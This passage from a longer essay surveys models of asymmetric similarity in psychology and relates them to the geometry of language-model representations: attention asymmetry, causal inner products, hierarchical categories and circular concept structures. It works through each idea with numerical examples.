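In 1978 the psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed keeping the points and adding a term for how crowded each point's neighborhood is. In her distance-density model, the dissimilarity of x to y is

d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + αδ(x) + βδ(y)

Here d is an ordinary distance, α and β are positive weights, and δ stands for density, such as the number of other objects within a certain radius. The idea is that people make finer distinctions among objects in a crowded region, which stretches the region out. If people attend more to the subject of a comparison, as Tversky assumed, α is larger than β. Suppose that x and y are 2 units apart, x has density 3, y has density 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1:

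- The dissimilarity of x to y is 2 + 0.5×3 + 0.1×1 = 3.6.
- The dissimilarity of y to x is 2 + 0.5×1 + 0.1×3 = 2.8.

The model is asymmetric whenever the two weights differ and the two densities differ. It reproduces Tversky's result for countries if prominent countries lie in crowded regions.

It also breaks minimality. The dissimilarity of an object to itself is (α + β)δ, which is 1.8 for x and 0.6 for y. If y were only 0.1 units from x, the dissimilarity of x to y would be 1.7, so x would be more like y than like itself.

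The model's distances still satisfy the triangle inequality, because the underlying distances do and a detour from x through y to z only adds (α + β)δ(y) to the density terms of the direct route. If z has density 2 and lies 2 units beyond y on a straight line from x, the direct route from x to z comes to 5.7 and the detour to 6.3. The model therefore cannot reproduce the Jamaica, Cuba and Russia example.

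Density can also produce context effects. Adding Poland to a set raises the density around Hungary, which makes Hungary less similar to Austria. This change is in the same direction as the one Tversky found.

The evidence for the model is weak. Krumhansl reanalyzed the Morse code errors that Tversky had used and found that, at equal distances, people confused signals from crowded regions less often. But crowded signals may differ from isolated ones in other ways. In *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, Corter (1987) pointed out that density correlated 0.77 with the number of shared features in one data set on digits. Corter, who had been Tversky's doctoral student, ran six experiments that changed the density directly. In the first, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. All of them saw the same nine ellipses. Half also saw three near copies of one ellipse, and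 the rest saw three near copies of a different one. Under the model, the copies should have made the copied ellipse seem less like the others, but the ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction, well within chance. Two more rating experiments and two in which people judged whether figures were the same or different also found no effect.

Density mattered only in the sixth experiment, in which people saw a letter briefly and chose its name from a list of six. When the letter was C, they wrongly answered E 40% of the time if the list also contained Q and U, but 29% of the time if it contained F and P instead. F and P look like E, and people sometimes chose them instead of E. Corter concluded that density affects how people choose a response but has little effect on how similar things seem to them.

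### Similarity plus bias

Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from properties of single items and need no asymmetric relation between them. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, sets out the model that Nosofsky used, which an earlier researcher, Eric Holman, had proposed:

p(i,j) = F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)]

The measured closeness of i to j, p(i,j), might be a rating or a rate of confusion. The similarity s is symmetric, r and c are the biases an item has in each of its two roles, and F is any increasing function. A bias could be the prominence of a country or a person's habit of giving a certain answer. People who name one letter more readily than another will make asymmetric errors even if each letter looks equally like the other.

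Krumhansl's model has this form, with distance (counted negatively) as the similarity and density as the source of the biases. So does Tversky's contrast model, provided that the saliences of separate features add up. In that case the salience of a's distinctive features is the total for a minus the part that a shares with b, and the formula becomes

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

In the earlier example, North Korea and China shared features with a salience of 4, and the totals were 6 for North Korea and 10 for China. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the shared term is 1.7 × 4 = 6.8 in both directions. Subtracting 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 gives 1.8 for North Korea's similarity to China, and subtracting 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 gives 0.6 for the reverse, the same scores as before.

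Two ordinary vectors can represent all of this. The first entry stands for the features the two countries share, the second for those of North Korea alone, and the third for those of China alone. Each entry is the square root of the salience of those features, so North Korea is (2, √2, 0) and China is (2, 0, √6). Their dot product is 4 and their squared lengths are 6 and 10, the three numbers the formula needs. Two fixed vectors can therefore yield Tversky's asymmetric scores, as long as the comparison uses their lengths. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, which removes the source of the asymmetry.

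Both theories reduce to similarity plus bias, so an asymmetry between two objects cannot show which theory is right. For example, Tversky explained the Morse code errors by the number of features in each signal, Krumhansl by density, and Nosofsky by bias.

The bias account rules out asymmetries that form a loop. If each item has its own biases, the direction of the asymmetry between two items depends only on which has the larger difference between r and c, and these differences put all the items in a single order. So if x is more similar to y than y is to x, and y is more similar to z than z is to y, then x must be more similar to z than z is to x. The opposite result for x and z would refute the account. Nosofsky himself described cases that stimulus bias cannot capture.

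Johannesson tested a simpler version that gives each item one number, its prominence. The closeness of i to j is their symmetric similarity multiplied by the prominence of j and divided by the prominence of i. Six people rated every ordered pair of nine countries on a 20-point scale. The model's average error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a symmetric model that predicted the mean of the two directions. But adding a number for each country always improves the fit. When Johannesson hid some of the 72 ratings and predicted them from the rest, the asymmetric models matched or beat the symmetric one only if no more than about 15 ratings were missing.

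*Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* reports more direct evidence. People rated the similarity of pairs of color patches before and after an unrelated task that showed them some of the colors ten times as often as others. Their ratings were significantly more asymmetric afterwards. Because the colors themselves had not changed, a natural explanation is a property attached to each item, such as familiarity. Tversky could accept this explanation too, since he counted familiarity among the things that make an object prominent.

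### Changing the weights of dimensions

Biases do not explain why the most similar option should change from one set of options to another. The usual remedy in spatial models is to let context change how much each dimension counts:

d(x,y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

In a simple example, Austria is at (0, 0), Sweden at (1, 3) and Hungary at (3, 1), where the first number is a political position and the second a geographical one. With a weight of 0.7 on politics and 0.3 on geography, Sweden is 1.6 from Austria and Hungary is 2.4, so Sweden is more similar to Austria. Swapping the weights reverses the two distances without changing any country's position. Each set of weights defines a proper distance that obeys all three axioms, so a context effect of this kind refutes only the assumption that the same distance applies in every context.

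Reweighting also accounts for why Jamaica seems similar to Cuba, and Cuba to Russia, but Jamaica doesn't seem similar to Russia. The first comparison emphasizes geography and the second politics, so the two short distances belong to different spaces, and the triangle inequality only applies within one space. But the model predicts nothing until someone specifies how context sets the weights. Tversky's diagnosticity principle was one proposal for how to do this.

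Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing in context*, applied the idea to word vectors. They used similarity ratings from 365 people for pairs of words within eight categories, such as clothing and vehicles. For each category, they trained a matrix B so that the cosine between Ba and Bb would match the ratings for words a and b, leaving the word vectors themselves unchanged. The matrix is a more flexible version of the weights above because it can mix dimensions as well as stretch and shrink them. For clothing, the correlation with ratings of held-out pairs rose from 0.14 to 0.55 with vectors from the language model BERT, and from 0.42 to 0.53 with older word2vec vectors. For professions, the correlation did not improve with GloVe vectors.

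These gains show that fixed vectors can contain information about human similarity that plain cosine similarity does not capture. They are weaker evidence that people use a different distance in each category. A full matrix for BERT has about 590,000 entries, while the clothing category has only 406 word pairs. Those pairs cover every combination of 29 words, so the words in the held-out pairs also appeared in training. The method keeps similarity symmetric, which Apallius de Vos and colleagues consider an advantage.

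### Asymmetric choices from symmetric products

The step that turns similarities into choices can also produce asymmetry, without biases or a special distance. For the vectors a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 2), the dot product is 2 for a and b, 2 for b and c, and 0 for a and c. Each dot product is the same whichever vector comes first.

Now suppose that someone names one item and asks which of the other two is most like it. A standard way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

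- Given a, the options are b with a score of 2 and c with a score of 0. The probability of b is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88.
- Given b, the options are a and c, both with a score of 2. The probability of a is e²/(e² + e²) = 0.50.

So a leads to b much more often than b leads to a, even though a is as close to b as b is to a. This happens because b has two good neighbors, which split its choices, while a has only one. In this example, the middle item receives more choices than it gives, much as a prototype does in Rosch's experiments.

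Psychologists had long used the same structure in the similarity choice model, which Johannesson includes among his comparisons. The model multiplies a symmetric similarity by a response bias and divides by the total over all responses. Language models also end with a softmax, which turns the scores of all possible next tokens into probabilities. Asymmetric probabilities, whether from people or a language model, can therefore come from symmetric similarities. This explanation suits tasks in which people choose or name something, but it does not cover Tversky's ratings of single pairs, which involved no competing options.

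### What a fixed softmax cannot do

The softmax is also limited because, if the vectors stay fixed, adding, removing or swapping other options cannot change the odds of choosing b over c, given a. These odds are the probability of b divided by the probability of c. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving e raised to the power of a·b − a·c. This expression doesn't include any other option. Psychologists call this property the constant-ratio rule.

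A single softmax over fixed dot products cannot reproduce the choices Tversky reported when people picked the country most similar to Austria. The odds of choosing Sweden over Hungary were 49 to 36, or 1.36, when the third option was Poland, and 14 to 60, or 0.23, when it was Norway. To produce these odds, Sweden's score would have to be 0.31 above Hungary's in the first set and 1.46 below it in the second, but fixed dot products give the same difference in both. If everyone chose by a softmax over dot products, the vectors or the weights on their dimensions would have to change with the set of options.

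The substitution account greatly weakens this argument by dropping the assumption that everyone chooses in the same way. In the earlier example with faces, the odds of choosing the original frowning face over the original smiling one fall from 2 to 0.5, even though no one's vectors or weights change. This is possible because an average of fixed softmaxes need not satisfy the constant-ratio rule, even when each softmax does.

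Corter's experiment with letters shows a similar violation. When people saw a C, the odds of answering E over O were about 2 when the list included F and P, and 6.5 when it included Q and U. But Corter's rating experiments gave no sign that nearby items changed how similar things looked, so a change in odds alone is poor evidence of a change in similarity.

*Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) gives a quick test of whether substitution can explain a result. Nobody with a fixed ranking would choose both Sweden from the set with Poland and Hungary from the set with Norway, so if substitution were the only effect, the percentages for those two choices would add up to at most 100. For Austria they add up to 109, and the excess is the 9-point shift already calculated from Tversky's percentages. The sum is 84 for a set about Israel and 98 for a set in which people compared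 billboards with paintings and warts, so substitution alone could account for both results.

Other experiments give better evidence that weights change. When Medin had people rate pairs of words, in two of the sets an added word reversed which of two pairs they rated higher. A general shift in how people used the scale could not cause this reversal.

A further experiment, which Medin and colleagues describe, had people choose between only two options at a time. The options were shapes that differed from a standard in angle, size and color. The design works as follows, with simple numbers for how far each shape is from the standard:

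| Shape | Angle | Size | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A and B differ most in angle, which favors B. B and C differ most in color, which favors C, and C and A differ most in size, which favors A. A person who always follows the largest difference will therefore choose B over A, C over B and A over C. If each shape had a fixed similarity to the standard, these choices could not form a loop, however angle, color and size were weighted. Each of 58 people made 144 such choices. With fixed similarities, about 72 of each person's choices should follow the largest difference, and fewer than one person would be expected to exceed 90. But 20 people did, and four others fell below 54, which indicates a loop in the opposite direction.

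Substitution cannot explain these loops, because people chose between only two shapes at a time and the loops were counted separately for each person. The weight of each dimension seems to have depended on which two shapes a person was comparing. However, people may have used a shortcut to choose, comparing the two shapes with each other one dimension at a time, while their sense of each shape's similarity to the standard stayed the same.

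Softmax models with fixed vectors also cannot produce attraction, in which an added option makes a similar but better one more popular. Medin and colleagues report strong attraction effects in similarity judgments. In a softmax, a new option adds to the total and so lowers the probability of every existing option. The same is true of an average over people with different fixed vectors. To produce attraction, the new option must change how the existing options are compared.

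If a researcher assigns one vector to each concept and compares the vectors by cosine, a concept's nearest neighbor is the same in every context. Language models are less restricted because they compute a token's activation from the preceding text, and often from the following text too, so the vector can change with the context.

### Direction in attention

In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. One matrix produces the query from the activation of the token that receives information, and another produces the key from the activation of the token that supplies it.

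The attention score from one token to another can differ from the score in the opposite direction. Suppose the query is the first entry of an activation and the key is the second. If token i has activation (1, 2) and token j has activation (3, 1), the score from i to j is 1 × 1 = 1, and the score from j to i is 3 × 2 = 6. If queries and keys used the same matrix, the two scores would be equal.

Scores of this kind can also form loops, which similarity plus bias cannot produce. With activations a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 1) and c = (0, −1), the same rule gives 1 from a to b and 0 from b to a, 1 from b to c and 0 from c to b, and 0 from c to a and −1 from a to c. Each step on the path from a to b to c and back to a scores higher than its reverse.

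Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, examined how much of this freedom trained models use. They combined the query and key matrices into one matrix W, so that the score from token i to token j is xᵢ·Wxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' activations. W is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives the same score in both directions, and a skew-symmetric part, whose score changes sign when the tokens swap. In the example with scores of 1 and 6, the symmetric part contributes 3.5 to each score, and the skew-symmetric part contributes −2.5 to the first and +2.5 to the second.

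Their symmetry score compares the sizes of the two parts. They describe it as 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and about 0 for a large random one. The formula they print has an extra factor of 2, which would double this range but does not affect comparisons between models. On the scale from −1 to 1, the symmetry score for random activations equals the correlation between attention scores in the two directions. At 0, knowing how strongly one token attends to another does not help predict the reverse.

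The median scores across layers differ with the kind of training:

| Model | Training | Median symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Predict hidden words from both sides | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | Predict hidden words from both sides | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT-base | Predict hidden words from both sides | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | Predict the next token | 0.12 |
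| Llama 3 8B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |

Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changes W. When token j helps to predict token i, training adds a multiple of the matrix xᵢxⱼᵀ, whose entries are the products of each entry of activation xᵢ with each entry of activation xⱼ. If xᵢ is (1, 0) and xⱼ is (0, 1), this changes only the upper right entry of W. If i also helps to predict j, training changes the lower left entry by a similar amount, so the combined change is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts hidden words can use each token in a pair to predict the other, but a model that predicts the next token uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones. Saponati and colleagues prove that next-token training instead tends to produce a few unusually large columns in W. The score then depends heavily on a few entries of the activation of the token that supplies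 the information.

Training the same 12-layer design in both ways separated the effect of training from other differences between models. Symmetry started at zero and grew much more when the model predicted hidden words. Starting such models with symmetric matrices also sped up learning on two of three datasets, where 12-layer models reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% and 35% fewer passes through the data. There was no gain on the third.

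One exception is ModernBERT, which scores barely higher than GPT-2 despite its training. The near-zero scores may have a separate cause. In the Llama 3 models and the largest Llama 2 model, which scores 0.02, several sets of queries share one set of keys. The smaller Llama 2 models, which score 0.12 and 0.17, don't share keys this way. Saponati and colleagues used one matrix for each layer, but a layer contains many attention heads with their own queries and keys, so a single head could be much more or less symmetric than its layer.

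These results count against the idea that a language model's internal comparisons must behave like distances. An inner product has to be symmetric, and W is far from symmetric in models trained to predict the next token. But an attention score measures how much information one token should take from another, which may be unrelated to how similar they are. For example, an adjective's representation may depend more on information from its noun than the noun's does on information from the adjective. Next-token models also block attention to later tokens, so within one text they use the score for each pair in only one direction. To find out whether such a model gives asymmetric answers about similarity, researchers have to test those answers directly.

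### Which models produce which effects

The table lists what each model can produce in principle. "Unequal self-similarity" means that some objects are more similar to themselves than other objects are to themselves. The last column is about the odds between two options when a third option changes.

| Model | Asymmetry | Unequal self-similarity | Shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points compared by distance | No | No | No |
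| Distance plus density | Yes | Yes | Yes, if density counts the options on offer |
| Symmetric similarity plus item biases | Yes, without loops | Yes | Only if the biases change |
| Distance with weights set by context | No | No | Yes |
| One softmax over fixed dot products | Yes, in choices | Yes | No |
| Average of several fixed softmaxes | Yes, in choices | Yes | Yes, through substitution |
| Attention with separate queries and keys | Yes, including loops | Yes | Only if the activations change |

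## Whether angles between concept vectors carry meaning

We can test whether cosines between concept vectors are meaningful by comparing them with people's judgments. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that they are, because a language model's outputs do not determine the angles between its vectors. Two versions of a model can give every text the same probability while the vectors for two concepts are 90 degrees apart in one version and 45 degrees apart in the other.

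### Identical outputs, different angles

To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation h with the unembedding vector u of each token in its vocabulary. These products are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Now choose any invertible matrix A, replace every final activation h with Ah, and replace every unembedding vector u with A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The two matrices cancel, so every score stays the same:

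(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀu) = h·u

For example, A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] turns (x, y) into (x + y, y), and its inverse transpose turns (x, y) into (x, y − x). If h is (2, 1) and u is (1, 3), the score is 2 + 3 = 5. Applying A to h gives (3, 1) and applying the inverse transpose to u gives (1, 2), so the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. But A turns the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71.

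Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also changes the angles between them without changing the model's output probabilities, because every score changes by the same amount and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. For example, adding (1, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

In the paper that linked measurement to intervention, Park and colleagues also point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so it cannot favor one version of the vectors over another that gives the same probabilities. In practice, the random starting point and any penalty on large weights will make some versions more likely, but neither has an obvious connection to meaning.

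Probes and steering vectors still work after the change, as they did in the toy model of cat and happy, with probe weights w becoming A⁻ᵀw and a steering vector v becoming Av. The change casts doubt only on the assumption about similarity.

The argument holds exactly only at the output layer, where the model uses the final activation just to compute these dot products. In most networks, each middle layer first rescales the activation according to its length. A matrix like the one above lengthens some activations more than others, and adjusting the later weights cannot fully undo that. A rotation would avoid this problem because it preserves lengths, but it also preserves angles. So angles in the middle layers are not arbitrary in the same way, though this alone is no reason to think they track meaning.

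### The causal inner product

If the outputs don't determine an inner product, researchers need another principle for choosing one. Park and colleagues propose making concept vectors perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. The male–female and English–French contrasts are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The English–French and English–Russian contrasts are not, because a word can't be French in one and Russian in the other. They call an inner product causal if it makes the vectors for every separable pair perpendicular.

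Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is statistically independent of the value of any concept separable from it. Learning that the word is French, for instance, should give no information about whether it refers to a woman. Under this assumption, they show that one causal inner product is

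⟨x, y⟩ = x·Σ⁻¹y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much their entries vary and how they vary together. Using this formula amounts to whitening the vectors, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

A four-word vocabulary shows how this works. The last two columns give the change in each word's score from adding a vector to the final activation.

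| Word | Unembedding vector | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| queen | (0, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

The step from male to female is (2, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (2, 2) for both sexes. The ordinary cosine between these two steps is 0.71. The covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying (2, 0) by the inverse gives (2, −2), whose dot product with (2, 2) is 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

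The same calculation turns a probe into a steering vector. The dot product of the final activation with (2, 0) is the score of "queen" minus the score of "king", so (2, 0) works as a probe for sex. It works poorly for steering, because adding a vector in that direction raises the score of "reine" relative to "queen" as much as it raises the score of "queen" relative to "king". Adding (1, −1), which points the same way as (2, −2), raises the scores of both female words by 1 and lowers the scores of both male words by 1, so the balance between English and French stays the same.

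This inner product removes the arbitrariness of A. If A changes the unembedding vectors, their covariance changes to match, so the angles between concept directions stay the same. But other causal inner products are possible, because stretching one of two perpendicular axes keeps them perpendicular while changing the angles between other vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but doubling the second entry of each vector lowers it to 0.45. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among these inner products, and they take the simplest. The choice keeps separable concepts at right angles but affects the cosines of related concepts, which people usually want to interpret.

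Their tests used Llama 2 7B and 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words, such as a verb and its past tense. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within pairs pointed in a shared direction far more consistently than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as the verb forms or the pairs of languages, were not. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the direction from male to female words did not.

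To test steering, they converted the male-to-female direction into a steering vector and added it to the final activation for the prompt "Long live the". "Queen" became more likely than "king", while the odds of "King" against "king" barely changed. At the last layer, however, the effect of this shift follows from simple arithmetic on unembedding vectors and is the same for every prompt, and there are no later layers to counteract it. The result confirms the geometry of the vocabulary, but it is weak evidence about steering in the middle of a network.

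The method also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in only one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. There are no obvious pairs of words for concepts such as sycophancy or truthfulness.

### Categories as polytopes and hierarchy as right angles

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these concepts. Adding the animal vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favoring dogs over cats. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, and with a suitable origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. This also gives the vector a definite length, whereas the earlier theory gave only a direction.

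When concept vectors have definite lengths, a category such as mammal, bird and fish becomes a polytope, here a triangle, whose corners are the three vectors. The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. The animal vector has to be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors, because it must not favor mammals over birds. It also has to be perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector, so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular vector that narrows animal to mammal.

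Suppose that animal is (2, 0, 0), mammal is (2, 1, 0) and bird is (2, 0, 1). Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal part. On this theory, a cosine carries meaning because it reflects how much of the hierarchy two concepts share. But it can't show which of two concepts is broader. The lengths show this, because the refinement always makes the narrower concept's vector longer. The example of North Korea and China relied on vector lengths for the same reason.

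Park and colleagues tested this on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words had about the predicted dot product with the vector, while random words had a product near zero. The vectors of categories close together in WordNet had higher cosines with each other, and the predicted right angles appeared throughout the hierarchy. These right angles did not appear with the ordinary dot product, so the result depends on the choice of inner product.

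Adding the plant-to-animal vector shifted the score difference between a plant word and an animal word by 5.1 on average. For pairs of mammal and reptile words, the average shift was only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the score difference did shift for many individual pairs.

### Meaningless categories with the same geometry

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha and colleagues argued that these right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere. They ran the published code on words for emotions, on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and on animal words with random unembedding vectors in place of the trained ones. Their plots showed the same shapes as the plots for animal words with trained vectors.

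They are clearly right about the polytopes. Any three vectors whose tips don't lie on a line form a triangle, and in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions a random fourth vector will almost never fall inside it. A triangle of mammal, bird and fish is therefore informative only if the words in each category cluster at that category's corner. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Kiho Park said that the theory predicts this clustering, but that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed.

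The right angles can appear even when the hierarchy is made up. Suppose that a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, so that whitening can make all its token vectors perpendicular, and that each vector has length 1. An invented category, "blegg", contains the tokens a, b and c, and a subcategory contains only a. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the dot product of blegg with either a or itself is 1/3. Blegg is therefore perpendicular to a minus blegg, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2 instead of 0, but the argument works with the average.) Gemma has 256,000 tokens, too many for all their vectors to be perpendicular, but random vectors with 2,048 entries are nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically of only about 0.02.

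Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines. He also found a flaw in the test with emotions, which was run without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

The revised paper adds several controls. One replaces each category's parent with a random category, and the right angles disappear. This control is weak, because the same thing would happen with any two unrelated vectors. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted vector is −0.71.

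Another control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. The right angles remained, which supports Golechha and colleagues, since in the shuffled data only the overlap between the word lists could have produced them. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer included every word used for the child category. The cosines were then around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero for the real ones.

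This control shows that words in a real category have something in common, so different samples of them give similar vectors. It is weaker evidence about hierarchy. If the animal vector is the average of equally large groups of mammals and birds, its dot products with mammal minus animal and with bird minus animal add up to zero, whatever the vectors are. The evidence for the theory is that the products were close to zero for individual categories, and the controls do not isolate that part of the result.

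The two sides also disagree about opposites. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions and saw a right angle between them as a defect. Park and colleagues replied that some contexts make both words more likely, so the two concepts can vary independently. Under the causal inner product, a right angle means that two concepts are separable, whether or not people would find them related. So even if the theory is entirely correct, its cosines do not measure similarity as people judge it.

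### Circles and distances along curves

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, Monday has a cosine of 0.62 with both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 with Wednesday and −0.90 with Thursday. The cosine is meaningful here, but as a measure of how many days apart two days are, counting the shorter way round.

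Shapes this clear may be rare. One researcher examined about 2,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder features in Mistral 7B and reported, in a discussion of *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that only the days and months looked clearly interesting. The search method could have missed other interesting ones.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived these circles from how often words appear together in text, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They started with word embeddings, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. The dot product of two words' vectors approximates how much more often the words appear together than chance would predict. For the names of months, this depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year, so moving every month forward by one barely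 changes the pattern.

Suppose, as a small example, that the dot product is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Because the dot product depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the cycle, the seasons differ along wave-shaped axes. From spring to winter, one slow wave has the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and another has 0, 1, 0, −1. Together they put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are four points on a circle. A faster wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, accounts for only a quarter as much variation as either slow one.

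For a sequence that doesn't repeat, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. The predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of language models. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use follows the seasons, which keep the months arranged in a circle. A circle in a model's vectors is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model does calendar calculations.

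Their work also helps to explain why distance along a curve can be informative when straight-line distance is not. They found that the association between two years falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. Suppose that the vectors have length 1 and that the cosine is e^(−gap/20), with the gap in years:

| Gap | Cosine | Straight-line distance | Sum of ten-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
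| 10 years | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 100 years | 0.01 | 1.41 | 8.9 |
| 200 years | 0.00 | 1.41 | 17.7 |

The straight-line distance between two years hardly changes once they are more than a century apart, so it can't be used to tell a gap of 100 years from one of 200. The sum of short steps along the curve is proportional to the time between the years. In this example, high cosines are informative, but a cosine near zero indicates only that two years are far apart.

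*Feature Manifolds* (Alexander Modell and colleagues, 2025) treats the values of a feature as points on a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface. It recovers the days of the week and a two-dimensional surface for color names. This approach removes the need to trust long straight-line distances, but distance along a curve still obeys all three metric axioms, so asymmetric judgments count against it just as much. Applying a matrix like A also changes distances along the curve, but not the order of the points.

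### Hierarchy from word statistics

A similar derivation bears on the dispute about right angles. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observed that words appear together more often when they are close in WordNet, and that this association also falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Suppose the dot product is 1 for each word with itself, 0.4 for "flower" and "tree" and for "bird" and "fish", and 0.1 for any plant with any animal. The axis that separates plants from animals then accounts for twice as much variation as the axis that separates birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that in regular hierarchies, broad divisions account for more variation than finer ones.

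They tested the prediction on many hierarchies of 15 words each. Both word embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched it much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. They then built artificial vectors from the exponential formula alone and repeated the test for right angles. The differences between child and parent vectors were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, and the pattern disappeared when children were assigned the wrong parents.

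This suggests that each side of the dispute is partly right. The near-right angles reflect the structure of real categories, but word statistics can produce them without any mechanism in the model devoted to hierarchy. It also suggests that the cosine only reflects which words occur together. Such words are often similar, but "coffee" and "cup" also occur together and are very different things.

Nava and Wyart considered only words with one token and one sense, at the output layer. Sakata and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), extended the study of hierarchy to the middle layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player". They used linear maps from narrower concepts to broader ones to study what researchers can read from the vectors, and this method does not depend on the angles between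 them.

### Lattices and cells

Two proposals from 2026 describe concepts as regions of the space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute, such as "has feathers", a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its vector passes the threshold along that direction. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalization and a closest common specialization.

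Xiong proves that such a lattice exists, but the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, including one made from random directions, so the lattice's existence is no evidence about language models. The experiments are more informative. They used three models and five domains, and measured accuracy with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. Linear directions recovered attribute labels written by GPT-4o with F1 scores of 70–83%, compared with 45–50% for random directions. Predicting which WordNet concepts include which others was harder, with scores of 57–77%. A cruder method based on averages scored 51–67% and did better in one of the 15 comparisons.

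Xiong's inclusion score is asymmetric. In a simplified version, it is the share of the broader concept's attributes that the narrower one also has. If birds have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles do both and also hunt, then eagles have both bird attributes, but birds have only two of the three eagle attributes. Linear readings of a fixed set of vectors are enough to produce an asymmetric comparison, without using any angle between concepts.

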